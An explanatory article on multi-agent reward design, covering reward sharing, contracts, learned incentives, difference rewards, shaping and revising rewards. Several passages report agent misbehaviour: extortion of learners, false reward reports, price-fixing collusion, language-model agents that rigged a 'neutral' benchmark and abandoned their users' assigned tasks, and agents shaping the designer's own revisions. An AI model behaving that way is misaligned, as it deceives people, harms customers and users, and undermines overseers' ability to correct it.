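In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Both receive a reward of 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. Each agent gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested agents both defect and receive 1 each.

Now suppose each agent passes a fraction s of its reward to the other. An agent whose partner cooperates still gets 3 for cooperating but only 5(1 − s) for defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 5s for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

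| Fraction passed on | Partner cooperates: cooperate, defect | Partner defects: cooperate, defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |
| 0.3 | 3, 3.5 | 1.5, 1 |
| 0.4 | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |
| 0.5 | 3, 2.5 | 2.5, 1 |

At 40%, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the partner does, and above 40% it is strictly better. The shared reward is then factored, since cooperating always raises the total. At 30%, an agent does best by doing the opposite of what its partner does, so one will probably cooperate while the other exploits it.

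In larger groups, agents need to share more of their reward to make cooperation worthwhile. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses a game in which N agents can each invest up to 1, and the group divides 1.2 times the total investment equally. If each agent passes on a fraction s of its net reward, split evenly among the others, an agent can invest without losing reward only when s is at least 1 − 1.2/N. This threshold is 40% for two agents, 70% for four and 85% for eight. Eight agents that divided all rewards equally would each pass on 87.5%, so agents that pass on the required 85% are learning from something close to the team reward, with all its noise.

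Sharing rewards can make full cooperation stable without changing the total reward. This is consistent with Holmström's result because the agents here also share what each one loses by cooperating. An agent can't share a loss that takes the form of hidden effort or inconvenience to its user.

### Contracts that the agents accept

A fixed share applies to every agent, whether or not it agrees. Christoffersen and colleagues instead let the agents choose their own reward transfers. One agent proposes a contract, which states how much moves between agents after each possible action. If every agent accepts, the contract takes effect for the whole game. Otherwise, they play under the original rewards.

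The paper's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents receive −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, it receives 0 and its partner receives −3. The contract requires a defector to transfer 1.5 of its reward to a cooperator. A lone defector then ends with −1.5, worse than the −1 it would get by cooperating. If its partner defects, an agent gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperation is now best whatever the partner does, and both agents prefer to sign because they expect −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

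Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. They consider only equilibria without threats that an agent wouldn't want to carry out. The transfers always add up to zero, but a contract can target whoever deviated. Holmström's team couldn't do this because it could observe only its total output. Since the contract has to identify who deviated, the theorem requires that everyone can see the full state and, in general, every action. If the next state always reveals who deviated, the contract can depend on the states alone.

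The theorem doesn't guarantee a fair division. The proposer can demand a signing fee that leaves the others no better off than before. In the example, the proposer could charge almost 1, which would leave it near 0 and its partner near −2.

The researchers trained groups of two, four and eight agents. Training ran for 10 million steps in the more complex games, including Cleanup. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, but cleaning earns no reward. A contract can reward an agent for each polluted square it clears. With a training method designed for contracts, the agents did nearly as well as, or better than, a single controller trained on the total reward. That controller has to learn about many more joint actions.

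### Agents that learn to reward one another

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, dropped the signed agreement. Their agents, called LIO, each learn when to pay the others, with no central designer adjusting the payments. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The agents act, and each receives its own reward plus whatever the others give it.
2. Each agent updates its policy on that total.
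3. The agents act again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payments in the direction that raises its own original reward in the second run, minus the cost of paying.

A reward that one agent gives another changes the recipient's behavior only after the recipient has learned from it. When an ordinary learner takes a "give reward" action, its own reward falls immediately, but the benefit comes many episodes later. This delay makes it hard for the learner to connect the action to the benefit.

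In the two-agent Escape Room game, one agent can earn a reward of 10 by leaving through a door, but only while the other pulls a lever and loses 1. The best total reward is 9. With three agents, two must pull the lever, so the best total is 8. Over 20 runs of each version, LIO agents came close to both totals. Ordinary learners that couldn't reward each other finished with totals below zero. Learners with a "give reward" action sometimes solved the game, but results varied widely between runs.

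Two LIO agents also learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, for a total reward near −2. When Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent defected and paid its partner to cooperate, for a total near −3. A payment slightly above 1 is enough to make a partner cooperate with a defector. That would leave the partner with little more than the −2 it gets when both defect, while the LIO agent gets nearly −1. As with contracts, the agent that sets the payment can keep almost the whole gain.

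### Agents that take others' learning into account

An agent can also influence how others learn without giving them rewards. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) treats many successive games as one long episode, during which the other agents keep updating their policies. The learning-aware agent maximises its reward over the whole episode, so it gets credit for actions that teach them to behave better later.

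In Meulemans and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner gets −1. Suppose an agent answers defection with defection, and answers cooperation by cooperating 60% of the time. A partner that always cooperates averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, more than the 0 it would get by always defecting. The agent averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. The researchers found that learning-aware agents develop this kind of extortion against ordinary learners, even if they start out always defecting.

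When two extorting agents meet, each one's policy makes cooperation worthwhile for the other, and both become cooperative as they continue to learn. In training runs across 32 random seeds, groups that mixed ordinary learners with learning-aware agents reached stable cooperation. Groups made up only of learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection, because no agent changed its policy during the long episode, so none could observe how its actions affected another's learning.

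The method is also sensitive to details of the algorithm. In experiments with neural networks, an earlier learning rule that weighted present and future games incorrectly led the whole group to defect. A designer can't assume that agents will cooperate just because they look further ahead.

### False reports, collusion and broken promises

**False reports.** Groves payments protect against one agent lying about its own value. If the agent that values the cluster slot at 7 reports 12, it wins the slot but pays 10 and loses 3. Reward sharing lacks this protection. Suppose both agents cooperate, each earns a reward of 3, and each should pass 40% of it to the other. An agent that reports a reward of zero keeps its 3 and still receives 1.2 from its partner. Sharing works only if the platform measures the rewards itself.

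Contracts and learned payments depend on what the agents can observe. If payment relies on agents' reports, an agent can collect it by falsely claiming to have cleaned the river. A payment rule can also become less accurate without any deception. After about 40,000 episodes of Cleanup, one LIO agent was paying for shots of the cleaning beam that missed the waste, probably because its actual partner had stopped missing and it no longer needed to distinguish hits from misses. Learning-aware agents don't need reports because they respond to actions, but in the experiments they could see those actions accurately.

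**Collusion.** Two agents that lie together can defeat Groves payments. Suppose a change is worth 1 each to two agents and -10 to a third, so the designer should reject it. If the first two each report 20, the total is 30 and the designer accepts. Neither pays anything, because the other's report alone would have been enough for the change to be accepted. Each gains 1, the third loses 10, and the group is worse off by 8.

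Contracts give colluding agents a stronger tool. In the pricing experiment, the sellers could sign a contract that fines anyone who lowers the price. Because the customers don't sign it, the theorem would predict the highest total reward for the sellers alone, which is a cartel's goal. Learned payments and learning-aware agents carry the same risk, since an agent can use them to teach a competitor to keep prices high. Banning private messages wouldn't be enough, because Anthropic's sellers colluded without them.

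In the contract experiments, an agent can't break its promise because the software changes its reward automatically. Outside a simulation, somebody has to collect the payment. A platform could hold each agent's tokens in advance and release them according to the contract. Holmström's outsider would find it harder to collect, because after poor work the agents would all prefer to divide the leftover output among themselves.

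Voluntary gifts give weaker protection. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that the option to give away reward doesn't change a game's Nash equilibria, because an agent does better by keeping the reward it promised. Learning-aware agents, which make no promises, shaped ordinary learners into cooperating early in an episode, then exploited them towards the end. Reputation may help when agents expect to meet again or when new partners can check how they behaved before. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, includes a reputation mechanism in which players face new partners each round and see those partners' past interactions.

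Agents sometimes keep an agreement that nobody enforces. In several of Anthropic's runs with incompatible tasks, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to test which language gave the fastest program and let the winner have the codebase. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it won. The other two then gave up the codebase and the tasks their users had assigned.

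## Updating rewards when the environment or the team changes

The LIO agent that ended up rewarding missed shots in Cleanup was using a reward rule that fitted its partner's earlier behaviour. Any reward can go out of date in this way, whoever sets it, and the resulting problem depends on what has changed.

| Change | Example at the bar | What may go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The world shifts | Visitors tolerate larger crowds | Formulas with old constants, learned models of G, agents' estimates |
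| Teammates learn | 42 agents come to prefer one night | Agents' estimates |
| Agents join or leave | Ten customers move away | Rules and critics built for a fixed team |
| The designer revises the goal | Only one night counts | Everything computed from the old G |

### A bar that tolerates larger crowds

Suppose visitors stop minding crowds so much, and the constant in exp(−y/3) rises from 3 to 6. The fourth visitor to a night used to change G by

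4·exp(−4/3) − 3·exp(−3/3) = −0.049

and now changes it by

4·exp(−4/6) − 3·exp(−3/6) = +0.234

A program that still uses the old constant penalises a move that now helps the group. The best arrangement has changed too:

| Attendance | G with constant 3 | G with constant 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Three on each of six nights, 42 on the seventh | 6.62 | 10.96 |
| Nine on four nights, eight on three | 3.46 | 14.36 |

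Under difference rewards with the old constant, the agents stay in the first arrangement and G stays at 10.96. If the designer recomputes the rewards from the current G, only the even arrangement is stable. Equal shares now also lead to the even arrangement, because agents rewarded that way always prefer an emptier night. Equal shares did worst before the shift but would do as well as any other reward after it, so a comparison of rewards in one environment may not carry over to another.

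A difference reward remains factored after any change in the environment or the team, provided that the designer computes both of its terms from the current G, because the proof compares two values of G at the same moment. The team reward remains factored for the same reason. A learned model of G, however, stays out of date until enough new data arrive, and rewards computed from it can have the wrong sign in the meantime.

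Correct rewards don't help agents that have stopped exploring. The 42 agents on the crowded night have learned to avoid quiet nights, and an agent that never tries one again will never receive the +0.234. Wolpert and colleagues reduced exploration over time in their bar experiments, which works well if the bar never changes. In the later sixty-agent version, Wolpert and Tumer kept exploration constant.

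### Teammates that keep learning

When teammates learn, the environment appears to change from a single agent's point of view. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) point out in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that the same action in the same situation can start to have different results, even though the environment's rules haven't changed. The usual proof that a lone learner will find the best policy then no longer applies. The reward stays factored, but the agent's estimates go out of date.

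Wolpert and Tumer had their agents give older rewards exponentially less weight. If each week counts 5% less than the week after it, the resulting average is as noisy as a plain average over (1 + 0.95)/(1 − 0.95) = 39 weeks. An agent with a difference reward needs about five weeks to detect the gain from moving between two nights of nine, so it can discount old rewards this quickly. With the team reward it needs about a hundred weeks, so its estimates will be either too noisy or too old.

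An agent's own learning can cause a similar problem if its reward contains a baseline tied to its current policy, as the aristocrat utility does. Suppose three actions give G values of 10, 6 and 0. The agent first picks at random and later picks A 98% of the time and the other two 1% each:

| Action | G | Reward while picking at random | Reward while mostly picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +4.67 | +0.14 |
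| B | 6 | +0.67 | −3.86 |
| C | 0 | −5.33 | −9.86 |

Both reward columns rank the actions correctly. But the agent's estimate for A falls towards 0.14 as it keeps picking A, while its estimate for B, which it rarely tries, stays near 0.67. The agent then switches to B, a worse action, until new rewards correct the estimate. The designer can fix the baseline's probabilities in advance or correct all the estimates at once. Here the baseline rose from 5.33 to 9.86, so subtracting 4.53 from each old estimate gives the values in the last column.

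### Agents that join or leave

The formula for a difference reward with absence as the default stays the same when the team changes. In the bar example, an agent's reward depends only on attendance on the night it chooses. If the three agents attending a quiet night left the team, the first agent to take their place would receive exp(−1/3) = 0.717.

Other methods depend on the size of the team. The guarantee for an optimised sharing rule covers only the number of agents the designer assumed, and a critic trained on the actions of eight agents has no input for a ninth. New agents also have to explore, and their exploration adds noise to their teammates' rewards if those rewards depend on what the new agents do.

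A spare agent can be worth keeping if other agents may break down. In the fridge example, the third agent has a difference reward of zero, so it leaves for any other job that is worth something. If agent 2 then breaks down, the team loses the 12 that the fridge was worth. Had agent 3 stayed, its difference reward in that run would have been 12. If agent 2 is missing from one run in ten, staying is worth 1.2 on average, so agent 3 should leave only for a job worth more than that. It can learn this only if agent 2 is sometimes missing during training, so a designer who expects breakdowns should remove agents at random from training runs.

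### A new goal

When the designer replaces G, the new rewards may favor the right choices but be too weak to change the agents' behavior. Suppose the sixty-agent bar has settled into its best arrangement, with the constant at 3, and the designer decides that only one night counts, with a weight of seven. If that is the night with 42 visitors, most of them should leave. But each receives −0.00009 for staying and zero for going anywhere else, so they have very little reason to move. If the agents restarted from random choices, eight or nine would attend that night, and each would receive about −0.8. Restarting could therefore be faster than continuing from what the agents have learned.

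Wolpert and Tumer warn that an agent becomes "confused" if its goal keeps changing in inconsistent ways. They don't rule out such changes, because the confusion may sometimes improve the group objective, G.

### Hints that leave the goal alone

Often the goal stays the same and the designer wants to change only the hints, which are extra rewards for useful steps toward it. Hints can teach unintended behavior. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) cites the example of a program that was learning to ride a bicycle to a target. Its designers added a bonus for every moment the bicycle stayed upright, and the program learned to ride in circles.

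Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to give hints without this risk. In their method, potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

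[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the run started but not on what the agent did. Shaping therefore lowers the total for every policy by the same amount and can't change which one is best. Riding in circles earns nothing extra, because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. If runs end, the designer must set the final potential to zero, or the total would also depend on where the agent stopped.

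Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to many agents. If the teammates' policies are fixed, shaping lowers agent i's total reward by Φ(s₀) whichever policy the agent follows, so shaping doesn't change which policies are best for it. A joint policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium with shaping exactly when it is one without shaping, even if each agent has its own potential or some have none.

Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. In Devlin and Kudenko's test game, agent 1 first chooses between a safe route, worth 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, both agents pick a or b. They earn 10 if they match and lose 10 if they don't. A deliberately bad potential gave 5 to the start, 10 to the risky route, 15 to a mismatch and zero to everything else. With γ = 1, the extra rewards were:

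| Route | Extra reward at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | −5, 0, 0 | −5 |
| Risky, agents match | +5, −10, 0 | −5 |
| Risky, agents don't match | +5, +5, −15 | −5 |

The totals are equal, but the agents meet the +5 for a mismatch before the −15 that cancels it. Devlin and Kudenko repeated each experiment 100 times:

| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The best outcome, 72% of the time |
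| Good potential, with 15 for a match | The best outcome, 100% of the time |
| Bad potential, with 15 for a mismatch | The safe route |
| Plain bonuses, with 30 for a mismatch | To mismatch |

The plain bonuses aren't differences in potential, so they don't cancel. A bonus of 30 outweighs the loss of 10, so mismatching becomes the best choice. The bad potential never made mismatching the best choice, but it did keep the agents away from the best outcome. Agents given the bad potential also settled sooner, after 10,000 episodes instead of 29,000, so fast learning didn't indicate a good hint.

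Devlin and Kudenko also prove that shaping has the same effect as setting all of an agent's initial estimates for a state to that state's potential. Shaping therefore influences what the agent tries first. A lone learner eventually corrects a bad start, but by then a team may have settled at another equilibrium.

### Potentials that change during learning

A designer may learn better hints while the agents are training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that changing the potentials is safe if the extra reward is

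F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent entered the two states. The cancellation works as before, but only if the designer uses the same value when the agent leaves a state as when it entered. Suppose γ is 1 and a state's potential rises from 5 to 8 while the agent is there. If the designer adds 5 on entry and subtracts 8 on exit, the agent loses 3 for visiting that state, and its best policy may change.

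Some researchers had assumed that an agent's behavior couldn't settle until its potentials stopped changing. Devlin and Kudenko tested this by giving each state a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever an agent entered it. A lone agent in a maze still learned the shortest route, of 41 steps, though more slowly than without the random potentials.

In a repeat of the two-agent game with the safe route worth 5, agents without shaping learned the best outcome less than 10% of the time, and agents with random potentials learned it more often. The random potentials contained no information about the game, so the improvement must have come from the change in exploration. Even a potential biased towards mismatching never led the agents to settle on mismatching.

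These guarantees cover only the hints. If the designer also changes the reward underneath them, the equilibria can change.

### Shaping with difference rewards

Devlin and colleagues combined shaping with difference rewards in two ways. In their first method, CaP, each agent receives G as its reward, and its shaping potential is the value of G without that agent. The potential doesn't have to be written by hand, and it changes automatically as the teammates do. The equilibria are the same as under the team reward.

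The second method, DRiP, adds a hand-written potential to a difference reward without changing that reward's equilibria. Over many steps, these equilibria can differ from those of G, because an agent's earlier actions may affect the term the designer subtracts.

DRiP produced the largest gains over difference rewards alone:

| Test | Gain | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Beach, 100 agents, one move each | Learning 23.8 times faster | Each agent's own section |
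| 100 × 100 grid, four agents | G 196% higher | Move away from the centre |

The beach problem resembles the bar problem, with five sections that are each best with seven visitors. The hint assigned seven agents to each of four sections and the other 72 to the middle one, and gave each agent a potential of 10 on its assigned section. This assignment is nearly the solution, so the 23.8 mostly measures how much it helps to give agents the answer. With a hint that favoured slightly overcrowded sections, the agents ended with a lower G than with difference rewards alone.

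The hint in the grid contained much less information. Four agents started near the centre and had to find four points of interest near the corners, and the potential was the distance from the centre. But difference rewards alone did worse than even local scores in this test, so the 196% gain is over a weak baseline, though DRiP also beat local scores with the same hint.

CaP beat the plain team reward in both problems. In the beach problem, it did worse than the team reward with the hand-written hint when there was one move, but better when there were five. Combining CaP's potential with a difference reward usually did worse than using the difference reward alone, because both contain the same information about the teammates and the combination only added noise.

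### Regrouping agents while they run

Sometimes the designer can't tell in advance which agents affect one another, and so can't compute the right difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer propose correcting the rewards while the system runs. They call the agents' learning from their rewards microlearning, and macrolearning is their term for an outside process that observes the system and revises those rewards.

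Wolpert and colleagues tested this on a version of the bar in which each leader has two followers that copy its choice. If a difference reward removes the leader but keeps the copies, it can favour the wrong night, as in this example:

| Night | G | G without the leader | Leader's reward | G without all three | Group's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 2 | −5 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

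A leader that is rewarded individually picks night B, although night A is better for the group. If the designer instead calculates the group's reward by removing all three agents together, and gives that reward to each of them, the leader picks A.

In the experiment, Wolpert and colleagues put the agents into random groups of three and gave each group one shared difference reward. Because the payoffs were designed to make wrong groups as harmful as possible, G started low and fell further. At week 500, the macrolearning program regrouped the agents by how strongly their choices had been correlated, and G rose quickly to the optimum. With random payoffs and regrouping at week 2,000, G dipped briefly before reaching the optimum. Without regrouping, G had stopped changing. Both results are averages over 50 runs.

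The task was easy for the program because the followers copied their leaders exactly and the program already knew that every group had three members. In a less tidy system, two agents' choices may also be correlated because both respond to the same event. Grouping such agents by mistake would add noise to their rewards, but leaving out a real follower would be worse.

Macrolearning also has no guarantee, because Wolpert and Tumer's proofs apply to a system that runs under fixed rules, and a change made from outside breaks those rules. They acknowledge that macrolearning almost always relies on the assumption that the change will help.

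### When the designer learns too

Macrolearning changed the groups once. A designer can also adjust incentives continually, with an outer loop that learns from G while the agents learn from their rewards. In the AI Economist, which Salesforce researchers introduced in 2020, simulated workers learn how to earn money while a planner learns which tax rates to set.

Agents take time to respond to a change in rewards, which makes the change hard to evaluate. Suppose a designer gives an agent a reward of p per unit of effort. An effort of a reduces the agent's net reward by a²/2, and the group objective G is a − a²/2. The agent's best effort is a = p, so G is highest, at 0.5, when p = 1. But each round the agent closes only a tenth of the gap between its effort and p. If the designer raises p by 1, effort rises by 0.1 after one round and by 0.88 after twenty, so a designer that judges the change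 after one round sees only a tenth of its eventual effect on effort.

With meta-gradient methods, the designer deals with this delay by calculating how a small change in the incentive would change the agents' next learning step, and how that step would change G. LIO's agents do the same with the rewards they give one another. The calculation requires a good model of how the agents learn, and even then, a designer who looks only one step ahead misses most of the effect here.

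A designer that reacts too strongly can make the system swing. Suppose it changes the payment each round by β times the amount by which effort falls short of 1, and both effort and payment start at zero:

| β | What happens to effort |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.025 | Rises smoothly to 1 |
| Between 0.025 and 1 | Overshoots, then settles at 1 |
| Above 1 | Swings further each time |

With β = 0.5, the payment reaches the right level in the second round. But effort is then only 0.05, so the designer keeps raising the payment. Effort peaks at 1.70 in round 14, where G is about 0.26, roughly half its best value. To avoid any overshoot in this example, β has to be at most a quarter of the agent's learning rate. Real teams have more agents and more noise, so the exact threshold won't carry over, but a designer still has to allow for the delay in agents' responses.

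### Reward programs revised between training runs

Another approach is to finish a training run, study what went wrong, revise the reward and train new agents. Each agent then learns from a fixed reward, but testing each revision takes a whole run.

Urgun and Gungor automated this for the cooking game Overcooked by having a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, revise a short program that computes each cook's bonuses. The game's own bonuses were clearly flawed because a cook earned a bonus of 5 for picking up any cooked soup, even one that no customer had ordered. In 150 test episodes, the cooks delivered 407 worthless soups and no others, and 386 of them contained a single onion.

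The procedure goes as follows:

1. A diagnostic program replays recorded moments from earlier runs and compares the reward for an action with the reward for standing still. This shows whether the current bonuses favour useless actions.
2. The language model reads the results, revises the reward program and may try the revision in short training runs.
3. The designers train new agents for 409,600 steps with each finished candidate, and the one with the highest task score becomes the starting point for the next round.
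4. After two rounds of two candidates, they train the winner again with a different random seed, and keep it only if it beats the original reward on average.

The model first tried penalties for useless actions:

| Reward | Reward for picking up a worthless soup, compared with standing still | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Original bonuses | +5.00 | 2.0 |
| Round 1: penalties for useless actions | −0.50 | 0.0 |
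| Round 1: shared credit for placing ingredients, with smaller penalties | +0.01 | 110.7 |
| Round 2: pickup bonus corrected | −0.01 | 111.3 |
| Round 2: same, with credit for the supplier when a good soup is collected | −0.01 | 128.7 |

Removing the bad incentive stopped the useless soups but didn't produce any good ones. The cooks started delivering only when the supplier also received credit.

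The score of 128.7 comes from one training run, and the designers chose that reward because it scored highest. With five new seeds, it averaged 87.2. The same model with the same tools but no diagnostic program averaged 37.3, and a simpler method, in which the model saw only training records, averaged 65.1. The revised reward's lead over the hand-written shared bonuses could be due to chance, given only five seeds. When Urgun and Gungor doubled the training time, the revised reward reached 168.0 and the simpler method 163.1, so much of the advantage over that method was faster learning.

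The results on two other tasks were similar. In a second kitchen, the scores were 380.4 with the diagnostic program, 372.1 without it and 194.8 for the hand-written reward. In a foraging game scored from 0 to 1, the scores were 0.88 with the program, 0.75 without it and 0.66 for the hand-written reward.

The search could use up to six full training runs per task, or about 2.5 million steps. That is practical in a simulator, but too slow if the environment changes every few days. Urgun and Gungor also had to write a separate diagnostic program for each game, so a change in the task may require a new one.

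### Agents that anticipate revisions

If a designer sets tomorrow's reward from today's behaviour, an agent that plans ahead has a reason to change today's behaviour. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each unit it produces above a quota, and each month's quota is its output in the month before. The first quota is zero. If it produces x₁, x₂ and x₃ in three months, it earns

x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) = x₃

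An extra unit of output in an early month adds 1 to that month's reward and takes 1 from the next month's. The two cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so an agent that weighs all months equally gains nothing from working hard before the last month. Economists call this the ratchet effect. An agent that values next month's reward at 0.9 of this month's gains only 0.1 from the extra unit, while one that considers only the current month gains the full 1 and works at full effort.

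Setting the quota from an agent's average monthly output over the past year doesn't solve the problem if the agent is patient, because an extra unit raises the quota by a twelfth of a unit in each of the next twelve months. Setting each agent's quota from its teammates' output works better. The agent then keeps the full reward of 1 for an extra unit, as it would with a difference reward, because its own output doesn't affect its quota. This fails if the teammates respond to the agent's output, or if all the agents agree to produce less.

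An outer loop that learns is open to the same kind of influence. Agents that take others' learning into account, like those of Meulemans and colleagues, could treat the designer as one more learner to shape. An agent can do this without understanding the revision process, provided it learns over a period that includes both its action and the revision that follows.

### Agents that hardly respond

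Some agents barely respond even to a large change in their environment. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) had 100 language-model agents work, shop and run businesses in a simulated district of Pokhara, Nepal. Business owners could change their prices and wages at any time. The researchers compared runs with one tourist arriving every two hours to runs with six arriving every hour, a twelvefold difference in demand.

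| Outcome | With twelve times the tourist arrivals |
|---|---|
| Business revenue | 4.62 times as high |
| Businesses with any sales | 1.50 times as many |
| Revenue per active business | 3.07 times as high |
| Wages paid | 1.03 times as high, within chance variation |
| Menu items with a changed price | About 0.3% of 3,981, much the same at both levels |

Wages fell from 90% to 20% of revenue because the businesses kept the extra money. Owners used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in a run of about 28,000 tool calls.

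The study tests how agents adapt, not how to design rewards. The agents weren't learning from a reward during the runs, and Regmi and colleagues point out that the prices were partly sticky by design. They also didn't test whether reminding the agents that owners could raise wages would have changed the result. But a designer who relies on prices or payments to guide such agents first has to check that the agents respond to them at all.

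Clear feedback didn't always change the agents' behaviour. About 95% or more of their attempts to invite someone to talk failed, mostly because the platform limited the number of conversations. The agents received the same plain error message thousands of times but did not measurably move away from the tool. Replacing the language model changed every outcome the researchers measured. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, although that test used only six pairs of runs.

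Some changes happened slowly. After two simulated weeks, the agents' ranking by wealth was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks, and to 0.75 in the one run that lasted 26 weeks. A designer who checked a new incentive after two weeks could wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

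## Errors and omissions in the group objective

A factored reward is aligned with G whether or not G describes what the designer wants. If G leaves out a harm, agents with well-designed rewards will settle on whatever is best when that harm is ignored, and will do so sooner than agents with poor rewards.

Suppose the sixty-agent bar has neighbours, and they lose sleep worth 5 on any night with more than twenty visitors. The designer forgot about them, so G is still the visitors' total enjoyment.

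| Reward | Where attendance settles | G | G minus the cost to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | Three on each of six nights, 42 on the seventh | 6.62 | 1.62 |
| Equal share | Nine on four nights, eight on three | 3.46 | 3.46 |

Equal shares scored worst on G but do better once the neighbours are counted, though only by luck. Agents rewarded with equal shares ignore the neighbours as completely as the other agents do, but they happen to spread out. The team reward leads to the same crowded night as the difference reward, but later, so the designer has more time to notice the problem.

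### The total or the worst-off member

If the customers were people, the designer might care more about fairness than total enjoyment and set G to the enjoyment of the worst-off visitor. The even arrangement would then be best, with a G of 0.0498, while the crowded night would lower G to less than one millionth.

The minimum is hard to learn from, though. Only agents on the fullest night can change it by staying home, so when the difference reward uses absence as the default, all other agents receive zero. In the even arrangement, four nights tie for fullest, so no single absence changes the minimum and all sixty agents receive zero.

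Adding up the logarithms of the visitors' enjoyment also favours an even spread, and it gives every agent a usable signal. The logarithm of exp(−y/3) is −y/3, so a night with y visitors contributes −y²/3, and each visitor's difference reward is

−y²/3 + (y − 1)²/3 = −(2y − 1)/3

An agent on the night with 42 visitors receives −27.7 but would receive −2.3 as the fourth visitor on a quiet night. It therefore has a strong reason to leave, whereas under the original G it had a reason to stay.

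### Several goals at once

In *Multi-Objective Multiagent Credit Assignment Through Difference Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Yliniemi and Tumer had 100 agents, 70 of one type and 30 of another, choose among seven bars. One goal was attendance near five at each bar, and the other was an even mix of types. The goals conflict because a very good mix puts one agent of each type in each of six bars and everybody else in the seventh.

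Each agent's reward was either the equally weighted sum or the product of its scores on the two goals, with each score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Agents trained on the weighted sum of difference rewards came close to their final performance after 1,500 of the 15,000 episodes. For every outcome that agents reached with a local or team reward, agents with a difference reward reached one that was better on both goals.

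Yliniemi and Tumer then made 20 of the agents selfish by resetting what they had learned and giving them a local reward. They measured the damage as the drop in the range of outcomes that the team's best results beat on both goals. The drop was 98.4% smaller with the weighted sum of difference rewards than with the team reward.

A weighted sum of difference rewards is itself the difference reward for the weighted sum of the goals, so it is factored. Multiplying difference rewards doesn't have this property. Suppose the group scores 2 and 10 on its two goals without a certain agent, which has two options:

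| Option | Adds to the goals | Product of the group's scores | Product of the agent's contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 3 × 11 = 33 | 1 |
| B | 3 and 0 | 5 × 10 = 50 | 0 |

The agent learns A, although B gives the group a higher product. A designer who wants G to be the product should multiply the group's scores before subtracting, which gives 33 − 20 = 13 for A and 50 − 20 = 30 for B.

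The product still worked better than the sum in Yliniemi and Tumer's other test, where 50 robots had to push a load to a target quickly and with little effort. The product of difference rewards gave the best results, and the weighted sum of difference rewards did about as well as the product of team scores. So the way of combining the goals mattered about as much as the way of assigning credit. When the weights favoured low effort from the start, the robots learned to do nothing. Yliniemi and Tumer avoided this by putting all the weight on speed at first and gradually moving it to effort.

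### Harm that either agent can cause

Even when G includes a harm, the agents causing it may have no reason to stop. Suppose a leak by either of two agents lowers G by 10, and a second leak adds no further harm. When both leak, stopping one leak leaves the loss at 10, so each agent's difference reward for leaking is 0. If leaking also saves each agent 1 in repairs, both keep leaking. No factored reward removes this kind of bad equilibrium.

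Shapley shares, which average an agent's contribution over every order in which agents could join the team, work here because they aren't factored. They give each agent a penalty of 5. If one agent stops, its penalty drops to 0 and the other's rises to 10 until that agent stops too.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, divide up harm in a different way. Their examples include warehouse robots that each do no damage alone but block a corridor for human workers when several carry large shelves through it. In their method, RECON, each robot first plans its own task. A monitor computes the penalty R for the combined plans, and also the lowest penalty Rᵢ that robot i could have brought about alone. If R_max is the largest possible penalty, robot i pays

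R · bᵢ / (b₁ + … + bₙ), where bᵢ = ½(R_max + R − Rᵢ)

The charges always add up to R. For the two leaks, they compare with the other methods as follows:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Difference reward charges | Shapley charges | RECON charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Leaks | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Stops | Leaks | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 3.33, 6.67 |
| Stops | Stops | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

RECON also gives each agent a reason to stop, but an agent that has already stopped still receives a third of the penalty for its teammate's leak.

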